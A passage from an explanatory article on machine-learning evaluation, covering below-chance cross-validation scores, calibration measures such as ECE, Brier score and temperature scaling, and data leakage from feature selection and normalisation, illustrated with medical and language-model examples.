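In a 2016 blog post on the paper, the neuroscientist Jo Etzel illustrates this with an example that has 12 items per class and three folds. In the fold shown, the class averages have opposite orders in the training and test sets, and the classifier gets one of eight test items right. Over many samples of pure noise, accuracy still averages 50%, because other samples have class averages that are unusually far apart and score above chance. But a researcher has only one sample, and may mistake a score of 35% for a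 real but reversed signal. Etzel treats accuracies below about 45% in such studies as a sign that something is wrong.

This kind of chance balance probably affected a recent medical study. Garg (2026), in *Cohort Effects, Not Treatment Response, Dominate Public Immunotherapy Cohorts*, tried to predict from gut bacteria whether 118 cancer patients would respond to treatment. A regularised linear model had a leave-one-out AUC of 0.34. Garg attributes this to the known downward bias of leave-one-out and warns against reading it as a reversed signal.

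The warning is sensible, but the bias can't fully explain the low score. Garg also ran the leave-one-out analysis on shuffled labels, where the same bias applies, and about 99% of the shuffled scores were at least as high as the real one. When Garg instead calculated the AUC within each of five stratified folds, which avoids the bias, it was still low, at 0.376.

Another of Garg's results suggests a better explanation. Response to treatment accounted for 0.68% of the variation in the patients' gut bacteria, less than the 0.85% expected from shuffled labels. Responders and non-responders were therefore slightly more alike than random groups usually are, and cross-validation tends to score below chance in such cases. Garg also tested twelve combinations of models and data sets with the five-fold method, so one unusually low score would not be surprising.

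### Comparing the remedies

Stratification keeps the share of each class the same in every fold. If it is exact, all training sets have the same class proportions, and the training average no longer shifts. With 50 oaks and 50 beeches in five folds, each fold gets ten of each species, so the majority classifier always trains on a tie.

Exact stratification is possible only if each class divides evenly among the folds. Thirty items in ten folds leave three per fold, which can't be split equally between two classes. Parker and colleagues found that even this small imbalance can cause a substantial bias. Austin and colleagues tested random data, leaving out five items at a time. When 20% of the labels were positive, each fold had exactly one positive and the average AUC was 0.50. The average fell below 0.45 when 10% of the labels were positive.

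Jalal-Kamali's 42 and 58 prompts don't divide evenly into five folds either. Any resulting bias would probably have lowered his probe's score, so it doesn't weaken his finding that the probe beat chance.

Calculating the AUC within each fold and averaging the results removes the bias even without exact stratification, and Parker and colleagues recommend it. This requires at least one item of each class in every fold, which rules out leave-one-out. Montoya Perez and colleagues warn that the average varies a lot when the data set is small. Averaging by fold also helps only with measures based on ranking, so averaging the accuracy per fold would still give Kohavi's majority classifier a score of 0%.

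For each left-out item, Austin and colleagues' rebalanced leave-one-out also removes one random item of the opposite class from the training set, so almost all the training data remains. Parker and colleagues had proposed the same correction in 2007 as "balanced" leave-one-out. On random data, rebalanced leave-one-out gave both the dummy model and logistic regression an average AUC of about 0.50.

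Leave-pair-out takes a different route to the same class balance. It holds out one positive and one negative item at a time, checks whether the classifier ranks them correctly, and repeats this for every such pair. The AUC is the share of pairs ranked correctly. The cost is a separate fit for each pair:

| Method, for 50 oaks and 50 beeches | Oaks and beeches in each training set | Number of fits |
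|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 49 and 50, or 50 and 49 | 100 |
| Five stratified folds | 40 and 40 | 5 |
| Rebalanced leave-one-out | 49 and 49 | 100 |
| Leave-pair-out | 49 and 49 | 2,500 |

Austin and colleagues found that adjusting each ordinary leave-one-out prediction for the training average works for logistic regression but can make other models look better than chance. A nearest-neighbour classifier that copies one label outputs only 0 or 1, so many items are tied. Subtracting the training average breaks those ties in favour of the items labelled 1, as the dummy model does. With very unequal classes, the adjusted AUC on random data was above 0.8.

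These methods only balance the classes, so none of them solves the problem with the city statements. One solution is to put all the statements about a country in the same fold. The probe then has no training examples about India when it is tested on India, so it can't learn the wrong association. In the four-run experiment, the researcher could hold out run 1 together with run 3, which has the reverse order. The two remaining runs would then show no link between the measurement and the condition.

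A reader of Marks's results suggested drawing both the training and test statements at random from the full data set, with replacement. This would remove the negative dependence, but with the suggested 500 training and 100 test statements from each file of 1,500, about 28% of the test statements would also be in the training set. A probe that had memorised them would score above 50% on noise.

Kohavi describes a similar failure of the .632 bootstrap, which also samples with replacement. It weights training accuracy by 0.368 and accuracy on the items not drawn by 0.632. For a classifier that memorises random labels, the estimated accuracy is therefore 0.368 × 100% + 0.632 × 50%, or 68.4%.

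The permutation test corrects for some of these biases, because the shuffled scores contain the same bias from class counts as the real score. If a pipeline's shuffled AUCs centre on 0.23, a real AUC of 0.45 could be evidence of a signal, even though it is below 0.5. But shuffling the truth labels of individual city statements would break the exact balance within each country, so the shuffled scores wouldn't show how much that balance had lowered the real score.

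The most reliable remedy is to test on a new sample collected independently of the training data. The number of oaks in the test set then doesn't depend on the number in the training set, and the earlier proof applies again. When new data are too expensive, a larger data set also helps, because random splits then differ less in their proportions. Marks repeated his experiment with 10,000 pieces of generated text, each ending in words such as "true" or "false" and "banana" or "shed", and no longer got accuracies far below 50%.

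## What predicted probabilities show about a classifier trained on noise

Accuracy depends only on which label a classifier predicts for each item, and AUC only on how it ranks the items, so neither measures whether its confidence is justified. Suppose the botanist trains a classifier on 100 leaves with coin-flip labels until it has memorised them all, and it then gives each new leaf a probability of heads of either 0.99 or 0.01. A constant classifier gives every new leaf a probability of 0.5. Both are at chance on new leaves, but the true probability of heads is 0.5, so the constant classifier's probabilities are correct while the memoriser's are off by 0.49 on every leaf.

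### Calibration and the reliability diagram

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, of the leaves it gives a 70% probability of heads, 70% should be heads. A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the predicted probability, so a calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. The memoriser's diagram for new leaves has only two points, at predictions of 0.01 and 0.99. The observed frequency is about 0.5 at both, since the labels are coin flips.

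Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number. In the version that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used, a classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it predicts. They sort the items into bins by confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ (share of items in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

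The memoriser has a confidence of 0.99 on every new leaf but an accuracy of 0.5, so its ECE is 0.49. The constant classifier's ECE is 0. On the training leaves, the memoriser is always right with the same confidence, so its ECE is only 0.01. Calibration, like the error rate, has to be measured on held-out items.

### Log loss and the Brier score

Log loss and the Brier score both judge each prediction separately, without bins. If p is the predicted probability of heads, and y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, then

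log loss = average of −ln(p) for heads and −ln(1 − p) for tails

Brier score = average of (y − p)²

Lower log loss and Brier scores are better. The memoriser assigns the correct label a probability of 0.99 on half the new leaves, for a log loss of 0.01, and 0.01 on the other half, for a log loss of 4.61. Its average log loss is 2.31, compared with ln 2, or 0.693, for the constant classifier. Its Brier score is the average of 0.0001 and 0.9801, or 0.490, compared with 0.25 for the constant classifier.

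These are both proper scores. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. For the Brier score, a short calculation proves this. If the true probability of heads is π, the expected score is

π(1 − p)² + (1 − π)p² = π(1 − π) + (p − π)²

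The first term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only when p = π. The expected log loss, −π ln(p) − (1 − π) ln(1 − p), also has its only minimum at p = π.

The average absolute error |y − p| isn't a proper score. If π is 0.7, forecasting 0.7 gives an expected error of 0.42, while forecasting 1 gives 0.30, so the score rewards overconfidence. On coin flips, every forecast has an expected absolute error of 0.5, so this score can't distinguish the memoriser from the constant classifier.

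Log loss penalises confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. If the memoriser's confidence rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, its log loss doubles to 4.61, while its Brier score rises only to 0.4999. If it assigns a probability of 1 to a wrong label even once, its log loss becomes infinite.

This severity is useful when there are few held-out items. On 20 leaves with coin-flip labels, any classifier gets an accuracy of 60% or more about a quarter of the time. But the memoriser needs at least 18 correct answers to get a log loss below 0.693, which happens in about 1 in 5,000 held-out sets. It needs at least 15 to get a Brier score below 0.25, which happens in about 1 in 48.

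### Why memorising leads to extreme probabilities

Neural networks and logistic regression usually learn by minimising log loss on the training items. Guo and colleagues point out that once a network classifies nearly all of these items correctly, it can still reduce the loss by making its predictions more confident. If a logistic regression classifier fits every training label, doubling all its weights leaves its predicted labels unchanged but moves its probabilities closer to 0 and 1, so the loss keeps falling as the weights grow. This happens to an unregularised probe with 8,192 weights trained on 100 randomly labelled prompts.

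Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, followed this process in a network learning to tell cars from trucks. Early in training, its ECE was below 0.05 on both training and held-out images, although it misclassified more than 20% of the held-out ones. As it came to fit its training images almost perfectly, its training ECE approached 0 and its held-out ECE rose almost to its held-out error. This is expected because a classifier that is always certain has an ECE equal to its error rate. With balanced coin-flip labels, that ECE would be 0.5, close to the memoriser's 0.49.

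Overfitting can also raise a classifier's held-out log loss, which scores its predicted probabilities, while its accuracy is still improving. When Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, its held-out log loss rose while its held-out error fell from 29% to 27%.

Not every classifier trained on noise is overconfident, however. Strong regularisation keeps the weights small and the probabilities close to the base rate, so a strongly regularised probe trained on random labels may be almost perfectly calibrated, with a log loss only slightly above 0.693.

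### Splitting the Brier score

A poor Brier score can mean that a classifier has learned nothing, or that it has learned something and is overconfident. Murphy separated these possibilities in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), written for weather forecasters. Group the items by their forecast p, and let f be the share of heads in a group and b the share of heads overall. Then

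Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = average of (f − p)² over the items

resolution = average of (f − b)² over the items

uncertainty = b(1 − b)

Reliability measures miscalibration, so a lower value is better, despite its name. Resolution measures how much the frequency of heads differs between groups with different forecasts. Uncertainty depends only on the labels and equals the Brier score of always forecasting the base rate.

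The memoriser's two groups both have f = 0.5. Its reliability is 0.49² = 0.240, its resolution is 0 and the uncertainty is 0.25, which add up to its Brier score of 0.490. For comparison, suppose two other classifiers are trained on real, balanced labels and are right 70% of the time for either answer. One is as confident as the memoriser and the other is calibrated:

| Classifier | Log loss | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution |
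|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoriser, 50% right, confidence 0.99 | 2.31 | 0.490 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Constant forecast of 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% right, confidence 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.294 | 0.084 | 0.040 |
| 70% right, confidence 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.210 | 0 | 0.040 |

The overconfident classifier that is right 70% of the time does worse than the constant forecast on both scores, even though its resolution of 0.040 shows that it has learned a real pattern. Its accuracy or AUC would also show this.

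The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated even though it doesn't distinguish positive cases from negative ones. Weather forecasters have long known this problem, since anyone can forecast rain at its historical frequency every day. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that reliable forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to be informative. Calibration therefore has to be interpreted together with resolution or AUC.

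A low Brier score can be uninformative if one class is rare. If 90% of the leaves are from oaks, forecasting a 0.9 probability of oak for every leaf gives a Brier score of 0.09, far below any in the table. The right comparison is with the uncertainty term, which is also 0.09.

### What recalibration does to a memoriser

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that reliability is the amount by which the Brier score falls if we replace each forecast with the observed frequency in its group. Replacing the memoriser's forecasts of 0.99 and 0.01 with 0.5 lowers its score from 0.490 to 0.25. Resolution is how far this recalibrated score is below that of the base-rate forecast. Here both scores are 0.25, so resolution is zero.

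A common way to recalibrate is to work with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 have log-odds of 4.6 and −4.6. Using held-out labels, the botanist fits a line:

recalibrated log-odds = intercept + slope × original log-odds

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) explains that a calibration slope of 1 is ideal and a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. With random labels, the true slope is 0, because the frequency of heads doesn't change with the prediction. The intercept becomes the log-odds of the base rate, so every recalibrated prediction equals the base rate.

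With a finite held-out set, the slope is only close to 0. Suppose the classifier gives 50 leaves a probability of 0.99 for heads and another 50 a probability of 0.01, and 27 of the first group and 23 of the second are heads. The fitted slope is 0.035, and the recalibrated probabilities are 0.54 and 0.46. Because the original predictions are so extreme, 100 leaves are enough to estimate the slope precisely, with a standard error of about 0.04.

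Classifiers that have learned a real pattern but overfitted have calibration slopes between 0 and 1. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* tested four models for COVID-19 patients in low- and middle-income countries and found average slopes of 0.37, 0.55, 0.79 and 0.85. With a slope of 0.37 and an intercept of zero, a predicted risk of 90% would correspond to a real risk of about 69%. Slopes below 1 could also come from differences in patients and measurements between hospitals, which Van Calster and colleagues note also harm calibration.

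Temperature scaling is simpler and has no intercept. It divides the log-odds by a single number T, the temperature, which is the same as multiplying them by a slope of 1/T. Guo and colleagues made the method popular for neural networks, but *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to a test of calibration that Cox proposed in 1958. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%.

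For a memoriser of balanced coin flips, the best temperature grows without limit as the held-out set grows. In the example with 100 leaves, the memoriser gets 54 right and the fitted temperature is about 29. If it gets 50 or fewer right, no finite temperature is best, because the loss keeps falling as the temperature rises and the predictions approach 0.5, or 1/K with K classes.

This works as a warning sign only when the classes are balanced. Suppose 90% of the labels are "oak", and the memoriser predicts "oak" for 90% of new leaves, always with a confidence of 0.99. It is right 82% of the time by chance, so temperature scaling lowers its confidence to 0.82, using a temperature of about 3. That looks like ordinary overconfidence, although the classifier has learned nothing about individual leaves. Fitting an intercept as well would give a slope of 0 and a predicted probability of 0.9 for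 "oak" on every leaf.

Recalibration can't add information. Temperature scaling doesn't change accuracy, and with two classes it doesn't change the ranking or the AUC either. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert likewise say that statistical correction can fix a forecast's reliability but can't improve its resolution.

### Recalibrating and scoring on the same items

Recalibration is a form of fitting, so it can overfit too. Suppose the botanist sorts 100 held-out leaves by predicted probability into ten bins of ten, and replaces each prediction with the share of heads in its bin. On the same 100 leaves, the ECE is then 0 and the Brier score averages 0.225, as if the classifier had found a weak signal. On new leaves the Brier score averages 0.275, which is worse than the 0.25 from predicting 0.5 for every leaf. With one leaf per bin, each recalibrated prediction would be the leaf's own label,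 as in the lookup table, and the Brier score on those leaves would be 0.

Methods with many weights can fail in the same way. Guo and colleagues fitted matrix scaling, which has 10,100 weights for 100 classes, to 5,000 CIFAR-100 images. It raised the 110-layer network's ECE on separate test images from 16.5% to 25.5%.

Even a single temperature can make the predicted probabilities worse if the botanist fits it to the original training leaves. Mattei and Loureiro show that if a classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration items, the best temperature is 0, which makes it completely certain of every answer. The memoriser makes no mistakes on its training leaves, so a temperature of 0 would turn its probabilities of 0.99 into 1 and make its log loss on new leaves infinite. The botanist needs one set of held-out leaves for recalibration and another for the final score.

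### Why small samples make calibration look worse

Expected calibration error (ECE) has the opposite problem in small samples, because it is too high even for a calibrated classifier. Suppose a classifier gives 100 leaves probabilities very close to 0.5, and the botanist sorts them into ten bins of ten. The labels are coin flips, so these probabilities are almost exactly right. But the share of heads in ten flips differs from 0.5 by 0.12 on average. ECE averages the sizes of these gaps, so they don't cancel across bins and the ECE is about 0.12. With 1,000 leaves in ten bins, the average ECE would be 0.04, and with 10,000, about 0.013.

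Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same bias with realistic predictions. They simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier whose confidence scores were distributed like those of an image network. With 200 items and 15 bins, the estimated calibration error was consistently well above zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated classifiers.

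Using fewer bins reduces this bias but can hide real miscalibration. If the botanist calculates ECE from the probability of heads and puts all the memoriser's predictions in one bin, the predictions average 0.5. About half the leaves are labelled heads, so the ECE is close to 0. Roelofs and colleagues recommend using bins with equal numbers of items and either correcting for the bias or using a rule to choose the number of bins.

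*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates calibration error by cross-validation. It fits a recalibration method to some of the held-out items and measures how much the method improves the predictions for the rest. If the classifier is already calibrated, recalibration can't improve its predictions on average. The estimate is therefore never too high on average, but it is too low when the method doesn't correct all of the miscalibration.

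Berta and colleagues tested this on 176 two-class classifiers, using simulated labels so that they knew the true calibration error. Most methods that fitted and scored on the same items overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of cases, compared with 13% to 34% for the cross-validated versions. The new method typically recovered 84% of the true error when the error was measured by absolute differences, but only 37% when it was measured by squared differences. They also prove that no unbiased estimator exists, even in a very simple setting.

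To judge whether an ECE is high enough to matter, the botanist can also draw new labels at random using the classifier's own probabilities, calculate the ECE, and repeat this many times. The classifier is calibrated for these labels by construction, so the results show how high ECE gets by chance. The memoriser's 0.49 would be well above that range, but an ECE of 0.12 from a cautious probe on 100 prompts might fall within it.

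### Language models that state their confidence

The same measures apply when a language model states how likely it is to be right. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, with a probability for each, and then to attempt them. After they excluded unclear problems and ones already solved, 87 remained. The average stated probability was 62%, but the model solved 9 (10%).

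The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 50%. Always predicting the actual success rate of 10% would have scored 0.093, though nobody knew that rate in advance. The model did tend to give higher probabilities to the problems it went on to solve, with an AUC of 0.714. Applying Murphy's split to the study's five probability bands gives a reliability of about 0.267 and a resolution of about 0.010, so nearly all of the excess over 0.093 comes from overconfidence.

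The AUC of 0.714 is weaker evidence that the model can rank problems than it appears. With 9 successes and 78 failures, the AUC of random scores has a standard deviation of about 0.10, so 0.714 is only about two standard deviations above chance. Some of the problems also had similar proofs, which makes the effective sample smaller. The evidence that the model is overconfident is much stronger, although some of the overconfidence probably comes from choosing only problems with high estimates, which tends to pick out the ones where the estimate is too high.

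*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models were reasonably accurate but, like the overconfident classifier in the table above, had worse Brier scores than a calibrated random guesser. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tests, but underconfident on easy ones. A model that is well calibrated on one set of questions may therefore be poorly calibrated on a harder set.

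## Leakage: when the pipeline sees the test labels before the split

Held-out accuracy on random labels averages one half only if the held-out labels had no influence on the classifier. But fitting the classifier is usually just one step in a pipeline. The botanist may also choose which measurements to use, rescale them and fill in missing values. If one of these steps uses the whole data set before the split, information about the test items can reach the model. Researchers call this leakage, and it can raise accuracy far above chance even on random labels.

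Leakage is common. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that had listed 648 affected papers in 30 fields by mid-2024. The clearest example is feature selection, which keeps only the measurements, or features, that look most useful.

### Choosing features before splitting the data

A standard textbook simulation has 50 items, 25 in each class, and 5,000 features that are all random numbers. The features have nothing to do with the labels, so every classifier has a true error of 50%. The analysis then goes as follows:

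1. Calculate each feature's correlation with the labels across all 50 items.
2. Keep the 100 features with the strongest correlations.
3. Cross-validate a nearest-neighbour classifier on those 100 features.

Over 50 repetitions, the cross-validated error averaged 3%.

Step 3 is sound by itself, because each classifier scores only items it was not fitted to. The leak is in step 1. With 50 items, the correlation between a random feature and the labels has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Among 5,000 features, about 100 will have a correlation stronger than 0.33 in either direction by chance alone, and step 2 finds these features.

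These correlations also hold in the test folds, because the features were chosen using the test items as well. In ten items picked at random, the number that five-fold cross-validation would hold out, the 100 chosen features still had an average correlation of about 0.28 with the labels. If the features had been chosen without those ten items, the average would have been about zero.

Each correlation is weak, but 100 of them add up. The features have a standard deviation of 1, so each one adds 2 on average to the squared distance between two items, or about 200 over 100 unselected features. Over the 100 features with the strongest correlations, the squared distance averages about 176 for two items with the same label and 224 for two items with different labels. Individual pairs vary by 25 or 30 around these averages, but an item's nearest neighbour will nearly always have the same label.

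A larger sample reduces the bias, because chance correlations get weaker. Suppose we keep the best 20 of 5,000 random features and predict by adding them up, with a minus sign for those that tend to be lower in the positive class. The approximate results for coin-flip labels are:

| Items | Typical correlation of the 20 chosen features | Cross-validated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.44 | 98% |
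| 200 | 0.22 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 56% |

Selecting features before the split can inflate accuracy even with a few thousand items, if there are many features to choose from. Tim Head's *Cross-Validation Gone Wrong* gives an example with 2,000 items, random labels and 50,000 random features, of which 20 are kept. When Head selected the features using all the data, a classifier built from decision trees got 61% accuracy in five-fold cross-validation. The calculation behind the table gives about 65%, so the trees did not use all of the spurious signal. When Head moved the selection inside the folds, accuracy fell to 51%.

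Leakage can also affect probes on language models. A researcher with 100 prompts and 8,192 activation values might keep the 100 values most correlated with the labels before cross-validating. If the activations varied independently, a probe on those 100 values would get more than 99% of coin-flip labels right in cross-validation. Real activations are correlated with each other, so the effect would probably be smaller.

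### The correct order

The remedy is to split the data first and treat feature selection as part of the training:

1. Divide the 50 items into five folds.
2. Set one fold aside, calculate the correlations on the other 40 items, and keep the best 100 features.
3. Fit the classifier to the 40 items, using only those features, and score it on the ten items set aside.
4. Do the same for the other four folds, choosing the features again each time.

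The features selected on 40 items have correlations with the labels that average about zero in the other ten, so the expected error returns to about 50%. The five classifiers will mostly use different features, which is fine because cross-validation estimates how well the whole procedure works, including how it chooses features.

This order works even when there are so many random features that one of them separates the classes well in the full data. That feature should also separate them well in any four fifths of the data and in the remaining fifth, so the cross-validated error would be low if the procedure picked it in every fold. But the procedure has to choose from the training items alone, and how well a random feature does on those does not predict how it will do on the rest. In a simulation with 20 items, 500 random features and a classifier that splits the items at one value of one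 feature, the cross-validated error averaged about 50% over 50 data sets, although it varied a lot from one data set to the next.

### Gene expression and a corrected bootstrap

Medical researchers ran into this problem around 2000, when microarrays let them measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample. Studies typically had few tumour samples, and some reported that a handful of genes could classify them with almost no errors. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, pointed out that these studies had either tested their classification rules on samples used to choose the genes or cross-validated only after choosing the genes.

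When they repeated the gene selection within each fold on two published data sets, the cross-validated error for small sets of genes was no longer zero. The published scores had therefore understated how many mistakes the rules would make on new patients. The genes may still be useful, since an error above zero can be far below chance.

Ambroise and McLachlan recommended ten-fold cross-validation over leave-one-out, or alternatively the .632+ bootstrap, with the gene selection repeated in every bootstrap sample. The .632+ bootstrap corrects the .632 bootstrap, which is too optimistic about memorisers, by giving more weight to the left-out error (the error on items not drawn) when a classifier overfits:

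R = (left-out error − training error) / (no-information error − training error)

w = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368 × R)

estimated error = (1 − w) × training error + w × left-out error

The no-information error is the error rate the classifier would have if inputs and labels were unrelated. For a classifier that memorises balanced random labels, the training error is 0 and the other two errors are 50%, so R and w are both 1 and the estimate is the correct 50%. If a classifier doesn't overfit at all, R is 0 and the weights are the same as in the older method.

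The practice continued after the warning. Four years later, *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* (2006) described the bias as well known but cited nine publications whose results contained it.

### Measuring leakage on 2,047 data sets

The simulations with random labels show the worst case. To find out how much leakage matters on ordinary data, Roth collected 2,047 public data sets with two classes. The medians were about 1,900 rows and 18 features. For each data set, Roth ran five-fold cross-validation correctly and then again with one deliberate leak, using the same folds and random seed. The difference in AUC between the two runs measures the effect of the leak.

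Roth groups the leaks into four classes:

| Class | Example | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation | Rescaling features using all rows | −0.007 to +0.001 |
| Selection | Choosing the best of several models by test score | +0.008 to +0.045 |
| Memorisation | Training on copies of test rows | +0.001 to +0.073 |
| Boundary | Using random folds when rows are ordered in time | +0.023 |

The boundary figure is the least certain. It comes from 14 data sets, and the effect was positive in only eight. The largest effect, +0.12 for credit card fraud, came from a subsample of 20,000 rows and shrank to +0.013 on the full data.

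Roth separately reports the effect of selecting features before the split. This selection raised AUC by an average of only 0.001 on 72 data sets with fewer features than rows, and 0.018 on 49 data sets with more than one feature per ten rows. The increase reached 0.10 on some data sets with about as many features as rows.

These numbers are much smaller than the effect in the textbook simulation, but that simulation has 100 features per item. Gene expression studies can have a similar ratio, so Roth's averages are a poor guide to them. Real data sets also contain some useful features, which tend to be selected whether or not the selection uses the test rows.

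Leaking labels has a much larger effect than leaking the other columns, as two ways of turning categories into numbers show. Ordinal encoding gives each category an arbitrary number, and fitting it on all rows raised AUC by 0.0006. Target encoding replaces each category with its share of positive labels, and fitting it on all rows raised AUC by 0.021, with a positive effect in 80% of the data sets that had categories.

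Target encoding leaks because each row's own label is part of its category's average. If every category has only one row, the encoded feature is the label, as in the lookup table. With coin-flip labels, the encoded feature would have an AUC of about 0.75 with five rows per category and about 0.58 with 50.

Roth combined four leaks in one pipeline: global rescaling, global feature selection, copied test rows and tuning on the test set. In 92% of data sets, their total effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

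The main results look reliable for data of this type. Roth developed the hypotheses on half of the data sets and checked them on the other half, where all the testable effects appeared again. Ten of the 13 predictions Roth wrote down in advance were right. But the study covers only tabular data with two classes and doesn't include neural networks.

### When normalisation matters

Many textbooks warn against normalising data before the split. Normalisation commonly subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If the botanist calculates these from all 100 leaves, the test leaves have influenced the training data, though their labels have not. Roth found that this mistake had an average effect of zero for logistic regression and random forests. The average effect was still below 0.005 when Roth cut the data sets to 50 rows.

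With 1,900 rows and five folds, the mean of the training rows typically differs from the mean of all rows by about 1% of the feature's standard deviation, so normalising with either mean gives almost the same numbers. The same reasoning supports the common advice that filtering features before the split is acceptable if the filter ignores the labels, for example by keeping the features that vary most.

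Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, take a stricter view, using an example with 240 rows from four batches, such as recordings from four devices. The batches differ in their average measurements and in their share of positive cases. Normalising all rows together gives 88.3% accuracy, compared with 82.5% when normalisation in each fold uses only the training rows.

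However, Baygin and colleagues wrote these results by hand to illustrate the idea, without running a classifier. The accuracy gap of almost six points looks too large, given that each training set has 216 of the 240 rows and the two means would therefore typically differ by only about 2% of a standard deviation.

The risk is greater if normalisation treats some groups of samples differently from others. This was one of the issues in a well-known dispute about microbes and cancer. In 2020, Poore, Knight and colleagues reported in *Nature* that traces of microbial DNA and RNA in tumours and blood could distinguish between many types of cancer. They had taken existing sequencing data from thousands of patients and searched it for reads (short stretches of genetic sequence) that matched known microbes. They then normalised the counts to remove differences between batches and trained classifiers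 on the result.

In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023), Gihawi, Salzberg and colleagues re-examined the data. They found that many of the supposedly microbial reads were human, because some microbial reference genomes contained human sequences. They also found that the normalisation had given each cancer type its own artificial signature, even for microbes that had no reads in the raw data.

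Suppose a microbe has a count of zero in every sample, so the raw column is useless for prediction. If the normalisation turns the zeros into 1.2 for one type of cancer and 1.5 for all the others, the same column identifies that type perfectly. Cross-validation can't expose the problem, because the test samples went through the same normalisation and show the same difference between cancer types.

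The original team replied in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore and colleagues, 2024). They found that, within single batches, classifiers trained on raw counts did about as well as those trained on normalised counts. They estimated that only about 1% of the genomes in their original databases were contaminated, and they still found differences between cancer types after removing human reads more thoroughly.

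The comparison within batches reasonably addresses the criticism of normalisation, because raw counts can't contain a signature that normalisation added. It doesn't settle whether the reads came from microbes, since misidentified human reads could also differ between cancers. *Nature* retracted the 2020 paper in June 2024, after expert reviewers considered the criticism and the reply and concluded that the problems affected some of the findings.

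### The random-label check

Baygin and colleagues recommend checking for this general type of leak by shuffling the labels and rerunning the entire analysis, including preprocessing and feature selection. The score should fall to about chance. If it stays well above chance, information about the test labels must be reaching the model.

One example of the check uses 60 random labels and 10,000 noise features. The classifier gets 56 labels right (93.3%) when feature selection uses all 60 labels, but only 31 (51.7%) when selection and tuning are done inside the training folds. These results are also written by hand, but they are realistic, since the textbook simulation found an even larger gap.

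The check works only if the shuffling comes before the feature selection. We can see the difference by applying it to the textbook simulation:

| Procedure | Accuracy with the original random labels | After shuffling, then selecting features | After selecting features, then shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features chosen on all items | 97% | about 97% | about 50% |
| Features chosen within each fold | about 50% | about 50% | does not apply |

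If the researcher shuffles the labels before selecting features, the selection finds 100 new features that happen to match the shuffled labels, and the accuracy is again about 97%. A score that high on shuffled labels almost certainly comes from a leak.

If the researcher chooses the features before shuffling the labels, the features match the original labels but have no connection to the shuffled ones. The classifier then scores about 50% on the shuffled labels, which looks like a clean result. A permutation test done this way is worse than no test, because it compares the 97% score on the original labels with scores near 50% and returns the smallest possible p-value for data that contain no pattern.

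Rerunning the selection after each shuffle keeps the permutation test valid even if the pipeline leaks. The 97% score on the real labels would then be similar to many of the scores on shuffled labels, so it would not be significant. But the leak still makes a real signal harder to detect, because it pushes all scores towards 100%.

This happened when Taha, Papariello and colleagues tried to predict how long 80 patients with neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, had survived after diagnosis (*Formal Analysis and Estimation of Chance in Datasets Based on Their Properties*, 2021). They selected features from about 16,000 genes, cross-validated a simple regression model, and got an accuracy of more than 97%. They doubted this result, so they replaced all the gene data with random numbers and repeated the selection and regression. The accuracy was still about 95%. The genes may have contained some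 information about survival, but this pipeline could not show it.

Taha and colleagues conclude that cross-validation doesn't protect against chance correlations when there are many more features than items. But they selected the features before cross-validating, which better explains the problem. They suggest estimating the score that noise would reach and subtracting it from the observed score. For two equal classes, their estimate is the expected accuracy of the best single feature when all features are random guesses. With 80 items and 16,000 features, that is about 72%.

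The estimate is useful for showing how much a leaky feature selection can find in noise, and on 1,000 random data sets it closely followed the scores that classifiers reached. But subtracting it from a classifier's score doesn't give a meaningful accuracy. A classifier that got all 80 of those patients and every new patient right would have a corrected score of 28%. Choosing the features within each fold removes the bias, so no correction is needed.

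One shuffle of the labels isn't enough to judge a pipeline, because scores from small samples vary widely by chance. The average over many shuffles is much more precise, so it can reveal a leak that raises the score by only a few points.

A chance-level average on shuffled labels doesn't rule out every leak. Suppose a hospital's data include a treatment that doctors give only after diagnosing the disease. The treatment predicts the diagnosis almost perfectly, but it isn't available when the prediction is needed. Shuffling the diagnoses breaks their link with the treatment, so the scores fall to chance and don't reveal the leak. Shuffling can also hide copies of test items in the training set, because a copy's shuffled label carries almost no information about the test item's label.

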